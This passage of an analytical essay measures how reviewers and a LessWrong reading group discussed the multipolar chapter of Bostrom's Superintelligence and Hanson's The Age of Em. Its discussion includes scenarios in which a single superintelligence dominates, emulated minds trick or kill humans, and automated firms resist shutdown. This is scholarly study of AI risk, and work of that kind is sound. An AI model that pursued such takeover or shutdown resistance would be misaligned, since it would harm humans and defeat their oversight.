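Brundage then says that Bostrom "broadens his scope beyond individual superintelligent systems" in the final chapters and considers society as a whole. But the multipolar chapter comes earlier, and has 32 pages on wages, ownership, population and the size of organizations. Brundage gives no sign of having considered these pages and found them weak, and seems to have remembered the book as being about individual systems until chapter 14.

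In *Machine Smart* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Dan Gordon divides Bostrom's argument into four parts: machine intelligence is feasible; an AI would probably improve itself quickly and become a singleton; the singleton might not be benign; and people should prepare. The multipolar chapter doesn't fit this outline, because the singleton appears in the second part and the third depends on it. Gordon accurately presents the singleton as something Bostrom argues for, but he never mentions that Bostrom also considered what would happen without one.

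Calum Chace, who writes about AI for general readers, gives a similar summary on his blog. In it, the first superintelligence quickly dominates all other life, so everything depends on whether people can limit its abilities or choose its goals. Like Gordon, Chace focuses his criticism on the control problem. He can't see why a mind that lives for aeons would keep obeying rules that people installed at its creation.

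The longest response is Ben Goertzel's *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), which runs 33 pages in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Goertzel was himself trying to build general AI through an open-source project called OpenCog. Early on he limits himself to what he sees as the book's main points, those about existential risk, and he never discusses the multipolar chapter. He barely describes Bostrom's methods of control either, so his article isn't useful for comparing word counts. Most of what he says about Bostrom concerns the motives an AI would have, the ways it might turn on people, and who should be allowed to build it.

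Goertzel nevertheless argues that if powerful AIs compete, those willing to build successors quite unlike themselves may beat those determined to preserve themselves and their goals. He also thinks open-source development would make a "balanced field of multiple AGIs" more likely, and guesses that this would prevent disasters better than a single project. The multipolar chapter is Bostrom's longest argument that such a balance could go badly, so Goertzel had good reason to answer it.

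A count of page references could easily mislead here. In his footnotes, Goertzel cites pages 179 to 183 for the claim that people would find a self-improving AI hard to predict. Those pages are in the multipolar chapter in the hardcover but in chapter 10 in the paperback.

Goertzel also warned early on that people who disagree with Bostrom can get drawn into arguing on his terms. He said they don't have to "accept their framing of the issues", meaning the framing shared by Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He objected mainly to the idea of an AI as a machine that maximizes a fixed goal, and much less to the idea that there would be only one. But he preferred the view of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, two researchers in Brussels, who described intelligence as a process in which a population of varied agents becomes better coordinated. Colleagues of theirs expected people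 and simple AIs to form a "global brain" that would become superintelligent as a whole. This is closer than most of Bostrom's multipolar chapter to the groups of agents that Tomašev and colleagues worried about ten years later.

### Attention per page

The table shows R, the ratio of attention per page, for the seven reviews. It uses the paperback's 32 multipolar pages and 93 control pages.

| Review | Words on the multipolar chapter | Words on the control chapters | R |
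|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 35 | 840 | 0.12 |
| Reason | 37 | 360 | 0.30 |
| Pacific Standard | 23 | 200 | 0.33 |
| Scientific American | 16 | 310 | 0.15 |
| Brundage | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| Issues in Science and Technology | 0 | 330 | 0 |
| Chace | 0 | 220 | 0 |
| All seven | 111 | 2,390 | 0.13 |

The multipolar chapter accounts for 26 percent of the pages in this comparison but only 4 percent of the reviewers' words about them. If the reviewers had written equally about every page, they would have written about 640 words on the chapter instead of 111.

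Three of the seven reviewers left out the multipolar chapter completely, which is not very strange. If each reviewer had picked five points at random from the five chapters, one or two would have missed it by chance. The other four noticed the subject but wrote almost nothing about it, which is more telling.

The idea that the chapter was merely outnumbered still fails when the material is sorted differently. Thorn's long argument about evidence accounts for a large part of the control total, but R is still 0.14 without his review. R rises to 0.20 if the chapter's last ten pages, on the return of a singleton, are left out and all 111 words are kept.

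Adding the 11 pages of chapter 14 on collaboration and races between projects raises the figure to 0.18, because Thorn, Bailey and Brundage together wrote about 90 words on those pages. That is eight words per page, compared with three and a half for the multipolar chapter. They were willing to discuss competition when the competitors were human teams racing to build the first superintelligence. One possible reason is that Bostrom made more recommendations there than in the multipolar chapter, which gave reviewers more to argue about. Reason's reviewer reports the call for a worldwide research collaboration, and doubts that rival countries and companies would all adopt Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of everyone. Brundage asks how competing firms could be persuaded to invest in one another.

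The sample is small, though, and not random. It leaves out reviews in the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Economist* and the *Telegraph*, the philosopher John Searle's essay in the *New York Review of Books*, and reviews in at least two other academic journals. If one of these had 300 words on the multipolar chapter and none on control, it alone would raise R to 0.5.

At least one critic noticed how much social science the book contains. In the *AI Magazine* article *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, Wilks (2017) describes it as mostly a long and stimulating essay on economics, decision theory and other social science. Wilks, an AI researcher, meant this partly as a complaint, because he found little in the book about how AI works. His description would also fit Bostrom's chapters on takeoff and strategy, not just the multipolar chapter. Still, a reader who didn't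 expect a story about one machine could evidently come away thinking the book was mostly economics.

### Hanson's count

In July 2014, three weeks after the book came out in Britain, Hanson counted how many reviews raised his main objection, which was to the premise that a single project could go from weakness to world domination within weeks. Of the few dozen reviews he found online, only two did, both on Goodreads. He remarked, half seriously, that this made him look like the one with the problem.

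Hanson counted reviewers who failed to question the argument for a single winner, so his count doesn't show how many ignored the multipolar chapter, which covers what happens without a single winner. Brundage shared Hanson's doubt about the argument but didn't mention the chapter. Thorn and the reviewer for Reason both mentioned the chapter without questioning the argument.

Hanson also devoted his own post to the premise. He set emulations aside to concentrate on software and didn't discuss the multipolar chapter. He can't have found the subject irrelevant, because two years later he published a whole book about a similar world. He presumably attacked the part of *Superintelligence* that most needed attacking if he was right, and other critics may have reasoned the same way.

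The count is indirect evidence about whether reviewers took a single AI for granted. If they did, they would rarely question how it came to be alone, and Hanson found that they rarely did. But reviewers whom Bostrom had persuaded would have been just as unlikely to question it. Hanson also didn't list the reviews, so nobody can check his count, and three weeks after publication, few of them can have been long scholarly reviews.

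### Headlines and selective readers

The simplest explanation for the low ratio is that reviewers wrote about the book's main claim. The Oxford Martin School's page for the book describes "this new superintelligence", on whose actions our fate would depend, and raises the question of constructing a "seed AI", one that can improve itself. A reviewer who began from that text would already have a single machine in mind. The computer scientist Ernest Davis begins the same way in *Review of SuperIntelligence* (Davis, 2014). He says that Bostrom expects an almost omnipotent superintelligence and wants to give it a sense of morality, then argues that this would not be as hard as Bostrom thinks. Although Davis criticizes Bostrom, he accepts Bostrom's choice of topic in his abstract.

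Lack of space alone does not explain why some reviewers left out the chapter. The magazine reviewers who mention many AIs wrote short pieces, while Goertzel had 33 pages and did not discuss the chapter. But a writer can organize a long article around a headline as easily as a short one, so this rules out only the version of the explanation that depends on length.

Several reviewers said they were being selective. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (0)* (2014), the index to a series of blog posts, the legal philosopher John Danaher says he has read significant portions of the book but not all of it. He says he will write about the parts he found most interesting, on whether AI could doom human beings and on strategies for containing the risk. Chace says he can point out only a few of the high points.

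The reviewers were honest about not covering the whole book, but their statements don't explain why so many people found the same parts interesting. Goertzel comes closest to giving a reason. He says existential risk had attracted the most attention from the media and intellectuals, so his choice was partly a response to earlier readers' choices. He also took existential risk to mean the total annihilation of the human race, whereas Bostrom's usual definition includes permanent ruin short of extinction. The multipolar chapter considers a rich civilization with no conscious inhabitants, which would count under Bostrom's definition, so a reviewer interested in existential risk didn't have to skip the chapter.

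Häggström (2014) gives a weaker hint of the same pattern. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote a review of the book and then five posts of "odds and ends" about it. The posts' titles concern incoherent human values, a plan to preserve the Milky Way, political reality, geniuses working on the control problem, and what makes a research accomplishment important. None refers to many AIs. His index also lists a 2013 post on the singularity from an economic perspective and another on the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, so he knew of economic work on the subject. But titles reveal little about the posts' contents, and his main review may well have covered the chapter.

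Some people may not have reached the multipolar chapter, or may not have enjoyed it. A July 2014 review on the Popular Science Books blog recommends the first handful of chapters to everyone and the bulk of the book to students of philosophy or AI, because the rest reads more like a textbook. Koch recommends the opening and closing chapters. But fatigue would also reduce attention to the control chapters, which are in the middle of the book too, and reviewers wrote 2,390 words about those.

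Three of the seven reviewers overstated how much of the book is about control. The reviewer for Pacific Standard says that the control problem occupies "the bulk of the book". Gordon says that an AI's final purposes, and how to influence them, take up most of it, and Chace says that the second half addresses control and motivation. The control chapters make up 29 percent of the text. From chapter 9 onward, they account for a little over half of the pages, and the multipolar chapter accounts for nearly a fifth. The earlier chapters on an AI's motives might explain part of Gordon's impression, but even with them the share is less than half.

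Chapter 10, on types of AI, is entirely about individual machines, so how reviewers treated it can help show whether the subject of many AIs put them off. Brundage and the reviewer for Reason each have one sentence that refers to AIs that only answer questions, and Thorn names the chapter without describing what is distinctive about it. These passages total about 80 words for 17 pages, or under five words per page. The multipolar chapter got three and a half words per page, and the other three control chapters got about 30.

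Reviewers therefore gave Chapter 10 almost as little attention as the multipolar chapter, even though it was relevant to anyone who pictured a single AI. They retold the ideas about how to contain a superintelligence and how to give it good values. Picturing a single AI could have helped make those two ideas the famous ones, but it can't explain why reviewers also passed over Chapter 10.

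## Who reviewed The Age of Em, and did they read it as a book about AI risk?

*The Age of Em* is almost entirely about a world of many AIs, so its reviewers could not skip the subject as reviewers of *Superintelligence* could. Their reviews can show whether they saw a danger in Hanson's world and whether they thought anyone in AI safety should do something about it.

Around the start of June 2016, Hanson counted three reviews in mainstream media, "2.5" at widely read blogs and five at other blogs in his blog post *Age of Em Criticism*. The half review was by the economist Bryan Caplan, who had posted what he liked about the book but not yet what he disliked.

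The mainstream reviewers hardly criticized *The Age of Em*. By Hanson's account, Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* came closest when she described some forecasts about what male and female ems would want in a mate as old-fashioned. Zoe Williams of the *Guardian* used the book to ask how a world without work should distribute resources. Ronald Bailey, who had treated Bostrom's em economy as an aside two years earlier, called Hanson's book "fascinating" in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Hanson noted that Bailey summarized the book in detail but barely evaluated it.

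The review page on the book's website later grew to 37 entries, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and a blog on construction economics. Hanson selected the entries, but not all are flattering. One extract calls the book possibly "one of the most inadvertently horrifying works ever created". The page leaves out Caplan, the *Financial Times*, *Reason* and the reviews in two academic journals.

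Five of the 37 reviewers had clear ties to AI safety or research on catastrophic risks: Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many readers in the field; Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford; Peter McCluskey, a private investor; Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; and Ariel Conn, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research. The first three were among the eleven reviewers in Hanson's early survey. Most reviewers came from outside the field, but AI safety readers did not ignore the book.

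The missing reviews are not random either. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson complained that most people found the book too weird, while a minority who expected rapid progress in AI found it not weird enough, and that minority wrote reviews. He had heard privately of many others who planned to cover the book until they realized what it was about.

### Could it happen, and could anyone know?

Many reviewers doubted emulation itself. Sandberg, who had worked on the subject for years, thought it could be defended fairly well, but wrote in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that Hanson had put too little effort into defending it. The physicist Richard Jones thought emulation would not be possible any time soon. Engineers design computers with a digital layer that can be copied without copying the physics underneath. Jones argued that evolution gave the brain no such layer, so an emulation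 would need a molecularly accurate model of how brains develop and change. Hanson replied that brain scientists do see familiar design principles in brains, and that he would rather trust experts in each field than a physicist's general skepticism.

The economist Tyler Cowen loved the book but said the future it describes would not happen. One of his reasons, quoted on Hanson's blog, was that the people he knew with expertise in neuroscience had never mentioned such a possibility.

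Alexander's doubts were more specific, and they bear on AI safety because he thought other kinds of AI would arrive before emulations. In his *Book Review* (2016), he objected that Hanson had set aside published surveys in favor of informal conversations with AI researchers. Researchers in the surveys generally expected human-level AI within 50 years. Those Hanson talked to said their own fields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in the past twenty years, and at 5 percent the whole distance would take 400 years. Alexander complained that Hanson asked no neuroscientist for a comparable estimate about emulation. He added that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological counterpart, as they built cars before they understood muscles, and that researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode worm.

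The economist Peter St Onge thought Hanson was far too pessimistic about wages. According to Hanson's *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, St Onge expected ems to cost so little to run that wages would be ten billion times subsistence. Hanson supposed that St Onge couldn't imagine labor being worth so little. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, wondered whether copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson answered that wages would still fall low if copying oneself freely were only as common among ems as pregnancy now is among teenagers. This reply is strong because one willing worker can fill a million jobs, so the taboo would have to hold almost everywhere to keep wages up. Even Caplan accepted the wage argument, writing in the favorable half of his review that Malthus's model had failed for centuries when applied to people but would finally work for minds that employers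 can copy.

Caplan, however, rejected Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every month. In ten criticisms on Econlib, he listed zoning, regulation, natural resources and location as obstacles that would prevent it. Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame those obstacles. Caplan answered that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and that even if ems arrived, one in a million would be a generous estimate of its chances.

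Others doubted that social science could support so much detail. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in the *Washington Monthly*, objected to Hanson's assumption that competition quickly leads to efficient institutions. Farrell thought real organizations come to resemble one another at least as much through politics and a preference for one's own kind as through competition. Kingsland asked whether a hunter-gatherer could have predicted the industrial world. Hanson's answer was that today's sciences help explain farming and foraging societies, so they evidently apply outside the era that produced them. But historians can check their explanations of those societies against evidence, which nobody can yet do for ems.

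### Alexander's economy without people

Alexander complained that the book was not strange enough, and went on to make the most substantial argument in any of the reviews. He asked readers to imagine a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and the customer is a mother who drives her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the workers with robots, and the inventor and the chief executive with algorithms, and each change raises profits.

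Next, the human shareholders give way to banks that lend only to increase their own value, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies. If every company does the same, the economy might still build mines, railways and even spacecraft, with no people left in it. Alexander called this the "ascended economy". He took the idea from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, who he believed did not consider it a bad outcome.

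Alexander saw the em economy as an early stage of the same change. He thought employers would use Hanson's "tweaks" much more aggressively than Hanson expected. An em has no body for a stimulant to damage, and if the simulated drug ruins its mind, the employer can reload a saved copy. An employer could also control the part of the em's brain that produces reward. Hanson had argued that slavery would be uncommon, partly because free workers would cost so little, but Alexander thought a worker whose boss controls those rewards is worse off than a slave. Such ems would never want to think about anything except the current task. He saw almost no interesting difference between an economy of these ems and one of machines, and was not sure what it would mean for the ems to be conscious.

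Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*. He was pleased that Alexander accepted nearly all the claims about what would follow from cheap ems and disagreed only about how likely and how valuable such a world was. He teased Alexander for seeing no value in work-focused lives while holding a full-time job and writing long essays in his spare time. Hanson also argued that employers would damage their workers by removing everything that seemed unrelated to work. He said that people who take breaks get more done, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that workers who build good relationships often beat those who focus only on the task. He added that love and sex can help people form and maintain such relationships.

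Hanson's reply is persuasive about the first ems, which would be copies of outstanding people whose minds nobody understands well, but weaker about what comes later. A commenter on his post observed that a tweak needs to succeed in only one em, since copies of that em could take over a whole industry if it did the same work with 10 percent less computing. Hanson admitted that he offered no long-term assurances. Alexander's worst case was mainly about the long term, so the two disagreed less than their tone suggests.

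Many of Alexander's readers questioned the ascended economy too, and his follow-up, *Ascended Economy?*, partly argued against his original post. He could imagine a closed loop in which one company makes mining robots from steel, another uses the robots to mine steel, and each sells only to the other. But he argued that the first companies exist to sell things to people, and later ones to sell things to those companies. He expected humans to remain the ultimate shareholders for a similar reason. An economy with no human customers or owners would therefore have to arise by accident, perhaps because each of a hundred layers of companies served the next one slightly badly.

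Alexander then argued that keeping humans as owners would not be enough. Companies already look for loopholes in regulations that reduce their profits, and an automated company would have no scruples unless someone had programmed them in. It could also be hard to shut down. His example was a ride-hailing program that takes payment in bitcoin and uses some of it to buy computing power, so arresting the programmer would not stop it. Once such companies became as intelligent as people, regulating them would turn into the problem of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Alexander cited Bostrom's doubts about controlling a superintelligence by giving it a goal and then forbidding certain ways of reaching it.

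No other reviewer connected Hanson's subject to AI safety research as directly as Alexander did. But he ended by saying he did not expect this future, because superintelligence would probably "explode while still in the lab", before anyone could build an economy around it. He thought a world of ascended companies might still give researchers a better chance than Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios, since people would see the danger coming and many systems would approach superintelligence at about the same time.

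This looks like a case of sidelining, though not a clear one. Alexander set the scenario aside because he expected a fast takeoff. He gave this reason only briefly in the follow-up, but he had argued with Hanson about it elsewhere, so he was not simply taking a fast takeoff for granted. He did not, however, ask how researchers should prepare in case he was wrong.

Alexander credited Land for the idea, and Sandberg compared it to dystopias in Bostrom's earlier paper "The Future of Human Evolution". Neither mentioned the multipolar chapter in these pieces, although it describes an advanced civilization with nobody conscious in it. Alexander knew the passage, because he had written a post called *Growing Children for Bostrom's Disneyland*, named after Bostrom's image for such a civilization. Still, a citation search of *Ascended Economy?* would find only Bostrom's views on control.

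### Would humans survive the ems?

Several reviewers thought Hanson too relaxed about the danger to biological humans. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing what humans own, and ems live through millennia in one human year, the chance per human year is around 40 percent. That result requires about 100 em generations in a year. Ems running at a thousand times human speed, with 25-year generations, would have only 40, which makes the chance 18 percent in one year, or 33 percent over two. These figures are still alarming, but they also assume that the risk never declines as humans and ems get used to each other.

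Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan repeated the challenge and said that humans would probably be wiped out within a year, a stronger claim than his own figure supports. Yet he also hoped the age of em would come. He expected employers to copy the most docile, "robot-like" people, in which case humans would stay in charge and, as he wrote in another Econlib post, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong. In his final summary, he said that AIs with robot-like minds are safe, but AIs with human-like minds could well commit genocide. Caplan treated this as a forecast of what employers would do anyway, while a safety researcher might have asked which minds to copy.

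In a comment under that summary, Yudkowsky disputed Caplan's claim that the economy could never double in a year. He did not mention the passage about genocide. One comment is weak evidence of his views, and he may have agreed with the rest or not cared to discuss it.

Baum (2017) gave the most direct warning in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review in *Futures* and the first in an academic journal. He argued that profit-seeking ems much smarter than humans would trick or threaten humans out of their wealth, and that humans would then probably die out or barely scrape by. He therefore called Hanson's support for speeding up the technology "quite possibly dangerous". Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that clever people have never taken all the wealth from everyone else, and that retirees keep theirs despite being physically and mentally weaker than the young. But the gap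 in ability between retirees and the young is much smaller than the one Baum had in mind. Hanson thought humans should worry more about what would follow the age of em.

The social theorist Steve Fuller reviewed the book for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, and Hanson quoted the review before it was published. Fuller compared humans' future position to that of other primates, whose needs people find hard to understand, and suggested that Hanson consider ways of giving other species a formal place in the legal system. Hanson said he had imagined humans and ems sharing the same laws and institutions, but conceded that with enough change, ems could come to see humans much as humans see animals.

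The table shows what eight reviewers made of the dangers.

| Reviewer | Field | Danger discussed | What the reviewer concluded for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Close to AI safety | Automated companies beyond human control | Regulating them would require solving Friendly AI |
| Sandberg | Close to AI safety | Loss of what makes humanity valuable | Researchers lack good tools for such scenarios and should still try |
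| McCluskey | Close to AI safety | Superintelligent software | No proposal, but Hanson leaves modest chances of huge risks unaddressed |
| Baum | Catastrophic risk | Humans die out | Question whether to create ems, and get more social scientists involved |
| Conn | Close to AI safety | Humans pushed aside, possibly to extinction | People should study the future and choose it |
| Caplan | Economics | Ems kill the first humans they meet | None |
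| Fuller | Social theory | Ems neglect humans | None, though he suggests legal protection |
| Farrell | Political science | Ems may be slaves | None |

All five reviewers with ties to the field saw some danger, but their conclusions were mostly general. In *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), a review published with an interview, Conn asks whether this is the future people want and whether they can stop it, but names no research that might help. McCluskey makes the sharper point that some readers will care about the chance that smarter ems could help humanity handle superintelligent software, and that Hanson tells them this scenario is unlikely without telling them what to do about an unlikely disaster. None of the five proposed a research project on how to keep competing AIs from harming people.

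### Other reasons to read the book

Many people valued *The Age of Em* for what they learned from it about the present. Cowen called it a "Straussian commentary on the world we actually live in", meaning that its real message lies beneath the stated one. Kingsland liked it as a survey of what researchers know about human beings. Farrell thought it widened readers' sense of what could happen, as good science fiction does, though this was not at all Hanson's aim. The engineer and writer Josh Storrs Hall compared ems to graduate students, since both do wonderful things with expensive toys for subsistence wages. Readers who enjoy the book in any of these ways have no particular reason to draw conclusions about AI safety.

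Such conclusions are not easy to find in the book, because Hanson was describing a world more than warning about it. Conn quotes him as saying that it contains only "the nearest beginnings" of policy analysis. Bostrom's control chapters, by contrast, set out methods that a reviewer could defend or attack. These reviews may therefore lack safety proposals because the book does.

The emulation premise also complicates the comparison, because readers who doubted it could set the book aside whether or not they pictured a single AI. Some reviewers still saw the wider argument. Sandberg wrote that minds anyone can copy are "economic plutonium", and that radical growth seems likely whether the minds are ems or other AIs. Alexander took out the ems and still got a frightening economy of competing machines, so doubts about emulation cannot explain why he set that economy aside.

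## How did AI safety readers discuss the multipolar material in 2014 and 2015?

Katja Grace presented every part of *Superintelligence* to her online reading group, one a week and in the same place, whereas reviewers could choose which parts to write about. If AI safety readers thought a world of many AIs was irrelevant, they should have commented less when the multipolar chapter came up.

Grace ran the group for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI and started LessWrong, and neither was an obvious place for the idea that many AIs would coexist. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post written when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Hanson described it as an organization built on the belief that "a single powerful mind" would soon rule the world. He was responding to a paper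 by Carl Shulman on how copied brain emulations might form unusually cohesive organizations. The institute hosted the paper, so it had some interest in emulations, but Hanson saw even this work as a supporting argument for the institute's main thesis. If the expectation of a single dominant AI reduced attention to the multipolar chapter anywhere, it should have done so in this group.

### Twenty-nine weeks with one book

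Grace announced the group in August 2014 in a post titled *Superintelligence reading group*. Each week, members would read about half a chapter and discuss it in the comments under a new post containing a summary, notes and suggestions for research. Grace added discussion questions in the comments. She welcomed newcomers and veterans, and told people without time to read the book that they could rely on her summaries. The comments therefore reflect the interests of a mixed group of LessWrong readers, only some of whom can have been researchers.

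The multipolar chapter got three of the 29 weeks in the schedule, or 10 percent, which is also its share of the book's pages. The control chapters got ten weeks.

LessWrong's *Reading Group* page lists each post's comment count and karma, the forum's score of votes for and against. The table groups the posts by chapter.

| Chapter | Weeks | Comments on each post | Mean comments | Mean karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
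| 9, methods of control | 13–14 | 48, 28 | 38.0 | 11.5 |
| 10, types of AI | 15–16 | 30, 38 | 34.0 | 11.5 |
| 11, the multipolar chapter | 17–19 | 38, 52, 35 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| 12, giving an AI values | 20–22 | 21, 33, 11 | 21.7 | 11.0 |
| 13, choosing the values | 23–25 | 98, 47, 12 | 52.3 | 13.0 |
| The four control chapters together | | | 36.6 | 11.8 |

The multipolar posts averaged 41.7 comments and the control posts 36.6, so R is about 1.14 per post. Only chapter 13 had a higher average than the multipolar chapter. The three multipolar posts covered 32 pages of the paperback and the ten control posts covered 93. Both groups drew about 3.9 comments per page, which gives an R of 0.99. This is almost exactly the ratio we would expect if the multipolar material was outnumbered but not ignored. The seven reviewers' R was 0.13. At that rate, the multipolar posts would have drawn five or six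 comments each, about as many as the questions Grace herself posted in a thread.

By karma, though, the multipolar posts did slightly worse than the others, averaging 1.5 points less, a ratio of 0.88. But all thirteen posts scored between 8 and 15, and readers may upvote a post out of gratitude for a good summary as easily as out of interest in the subject.

### How sturdy is the ratio?

Participation fell steeply over the seven months, from 233 comments on the first post to an average of 22.5 on the last four. This decline gave the multipolar posts only a small advantage over the control posts, because the multipolar chapter sits in the middle of the control chapters, with four control posts before it and six after. The average multipolar post appeared in week 18 and the average control post in week 19.3.

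A few other choices change the result more.

| Way of counting | Multipolar mean | Control mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen posts | 41.7 | 36.6 | 1.14 |
| Without the two control posts of December 23 and 30 | 41.7 | 37.3 | 1.12 |
| Without the post on coherent extrapolated volition | 41.7 | 29.8 | 1.40 |
| Only the three control posts on either side | 41.7 | 26.8 | 1.55 |
| Without week 18 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 1.00 |
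| Counting week 22 as multipolar | 34.0 | 39.4 | 0.86 |

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. LessWrong users had already discussed the idea, and the post on it drew 98 comments, twice as many as any other control post. Using medians is a milder way to limit that post's influence, and gives 38 comments against 31.5, a ratio of 1.21.

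One participant in the week 18 discussion was presumably Robin Hanson, since another member called him "Robin" and he argued Hanson's positions. People may well have written some of the post's 52 comments because they could argue with him. The other two multipolar posts averaged as many comments as the control posts.

Week 22 covered the last part of chapter 12, including Bostrom's pages on institution design, which discuss arranging many AIs to watch one another. It drew 11 comments, the fewest of the 29 weeks. If those pages count as multipolar material, the ratio is 0.86. This figure is the hardest to reconcile with the view that LessWrong readers treated the subject fairly, because those pages are the closest *Superintelligence* comes to a safety method involving many AIs.

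Grace's own questions inflate the counts in every thread. Subtracting six comments from each post moves the ratio only from 1.14 to 1.17.

Three posts are a small sample. There are 286 ways to pick three of the thirteen posts, and in 86 of them, or 30 percent, the three average at least as many comments as the multipolar posts did. The figures therefore give no reason to think that readers preferred the multipolar chapter, but they are better evidence against strong neglect. An R of 0.5 would mean about 21 comments per multipolar post, and all three had at least 35. All three also drew more comments than the week 10 post, which had 33, although that post appeared seven weeks before the first multipolar one, when the group was more active. Its topic was "instrumentally convergent goals", the famous argument that an AI with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid being switched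 off.

### What people talked about

A comment count can't distinguish an argument about wages from a joke, so the threads need reading as well.

Roughly half of the 38 comments under *Superintelligence 17* concern horses, wages, population or redistribution. Most people who replied to Grace accepted the comparison between workers and horses. One commenter liked it as a reply to economists who expect progress to keep raising wages indefinitely. Grace's post had cited one such economist, Tyler Cowen, who thought that machines would always complement somebody's labor. He predicted that people who work well with machines would get rich and employ many others as what "you might call personal servants".

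The commenters argued most about whether population growth would push everyone down to subsistence. One asked whether people who are short of money would have fewer children, because they can't afford them, or more, as many poor people historically did. Another thought that theft might keep redistributing wealth, so that the economy never settled into Bostrom's long-run state. A third suggested that humans could stay ahead of scarcity by spreading through space. Someone replied that the volume settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. Between year 10 and year 20, for example, the reachable volume grows eightfold, but a population that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold.

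Readers also observed that if a digital mind can pay to copy itself, it is hard to keep three principles that many people hold: that everyone should have the vote, that almost everyone should be free to reproduce, and that nobody should be able to buy an election. A rich mind could create voters by copying itself. One reader predicted in reply that people would avoid the problem by refusing to count digital minds as persons.

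Seven or eight later comments in the thread discuss Bostrom's suggestion that much human art exists to signal wealth, and whether a man could court a woman with an audited bank statement. A professional artist found the idea chilling. The topic comes from the multipolar chapter, but the commenters had more or less stopped talking about AI.

The 52 comments under *Superintelligence 18* began with emulations. A participant, presumably Hanson, objected to comparing poorly paid ems with slaves. He pointed out that most people in history were poor but not slaves, and that ems would have no hunger or sickness and could live in surroundings that look luxurious to us. Another member replied that this would last only as long as the luxury didn't distract them from work, because ems indifferent to it would outcompete the rest. LessWrong readers had this discussion more than a year before *The Age of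 Em* came out, and Alexander and Hanson had much the same argument in 2016.

One commenter doubted that any of this would happen, arguing that the society that first builds emulations will be the richest in history and that rich societies have tended to take the right to a decent life more seriously. Two people answered that shared ethics aren't enough without coordination, because selection still favors whoever copies themselves most. A small difference in growth is enough, since a group that starts at 1 percent of the population and grows 10 percent faster per year than the rest becomes the majority in under fifty years.

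### Citizen units

About a quarter of the week 18 thread was about one proposal, the closest anyone in these discussions came to designing a safeguard. A member suggested giving political rights to "citizen units" instead of individual minds. A unit would be one person and all of that person's copies, however many there were. Each unit would get a fixed number of votes, a basic income and the freedom to organize itself. An em who made a thousand copies would gain no extra votes or income, and would have to support the copies from the unit's budget.

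This develops the one escape from Malthusian poverty that Bostrom mentioned, in which parents use their own wealth to endow their offspring. It also deals with the problem of manufactured voters.

Other participants found difficulties in the proposal. Copies drift apart over time, so a copy eventually becomes more like a child, and the law would have to specify when it could leave the unit and when the other members could no longer delete it. The proposer suggested yearly quotas, tied to economic growth, for copies that want independence. Someone else noted that a unit spending its income on leisure would have to defend itself, militarily or politically, against units that spend everything on competing.

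The proposer replied that he was assuming a monopoly of power that enforced the law. A commenter responded that any system becomes feasible with such a monopoly, and that anyone who asks where the monopoly comes from is "back to a singleton scenario". Earlier in the thread, a commenter had similarly argued that strict limits on reproduction would probably need a singleton to enforce them.

These readers took competition among many minds seriously, but when they tried to work out how to make it safe, their solutions needed one power above all the others. Such a singleton may not be necessary, since national governments enforce laws on powerful firms without ruling the world, but nobody in the thread pursued this point.

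### Research and Grace's note on consensus

Grace listed seven research topics in each of the first two posts, including how likely one superintelligence is compared with many, which kinds of multipolar outcome are possible, and which regulations governments would adopt to prevent the worst of them. No commenter on either post took up a topic or proposed another. Grace also asked whether people should prepare for very low wages or very high populations, and nobody replied. Her post had quoted another writer's idea that the government should buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18, with limits on selling it early.

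One commenter suggested a rough idea for a safety method, in which a careful group might deliberately create many instances of a nearly finished superintelligence so that they would compete and perhaps learn to tolerate one another and humans. The only person who replied directly addressed a different point, about the military.

The 125 comments contained a lot of conversation but very little that anyone could build on. The lack of research proposals doesn't by itself suggest that readers neglected this subject in particular, since they rarely commit to a research project under a weekly blog post. It would suggest neglect only if the control threads contained noticeably more proposals.

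Grace also wrote in the week 17 post that the "small space" the book gave to multipolar outcomes was probably not a sign of wide agreement that a singleton was more likely or more important. She gave Hanson as an example of someone who thought otherwise, and warned readers that the week would be "fairly Robin Hanson themed".

Grace's testimony is useful because she was writing for MIRI and could have been expected to share its outlook. She noticed the imbalance at the time and told her readers not to infer too much from it. However, she cited no survey and named only Hanson, and "perhaps the loudest proponent" of a view can stand out because few others hold it. People can also share a framing without a consensus, since they can disagree about how many AIs there will be and still work only on the case of one.

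In the thread, readers who favored a singleton mostly argued for a single winner rather than taking one for granted. One expected armed forces to get the first superintelligence and use it to stop anyone else from having one. Others replied that this assumes a decisive lead, which might never exist if progress is incremental, and that emulations could produce a world of many minds well before superintelligence.

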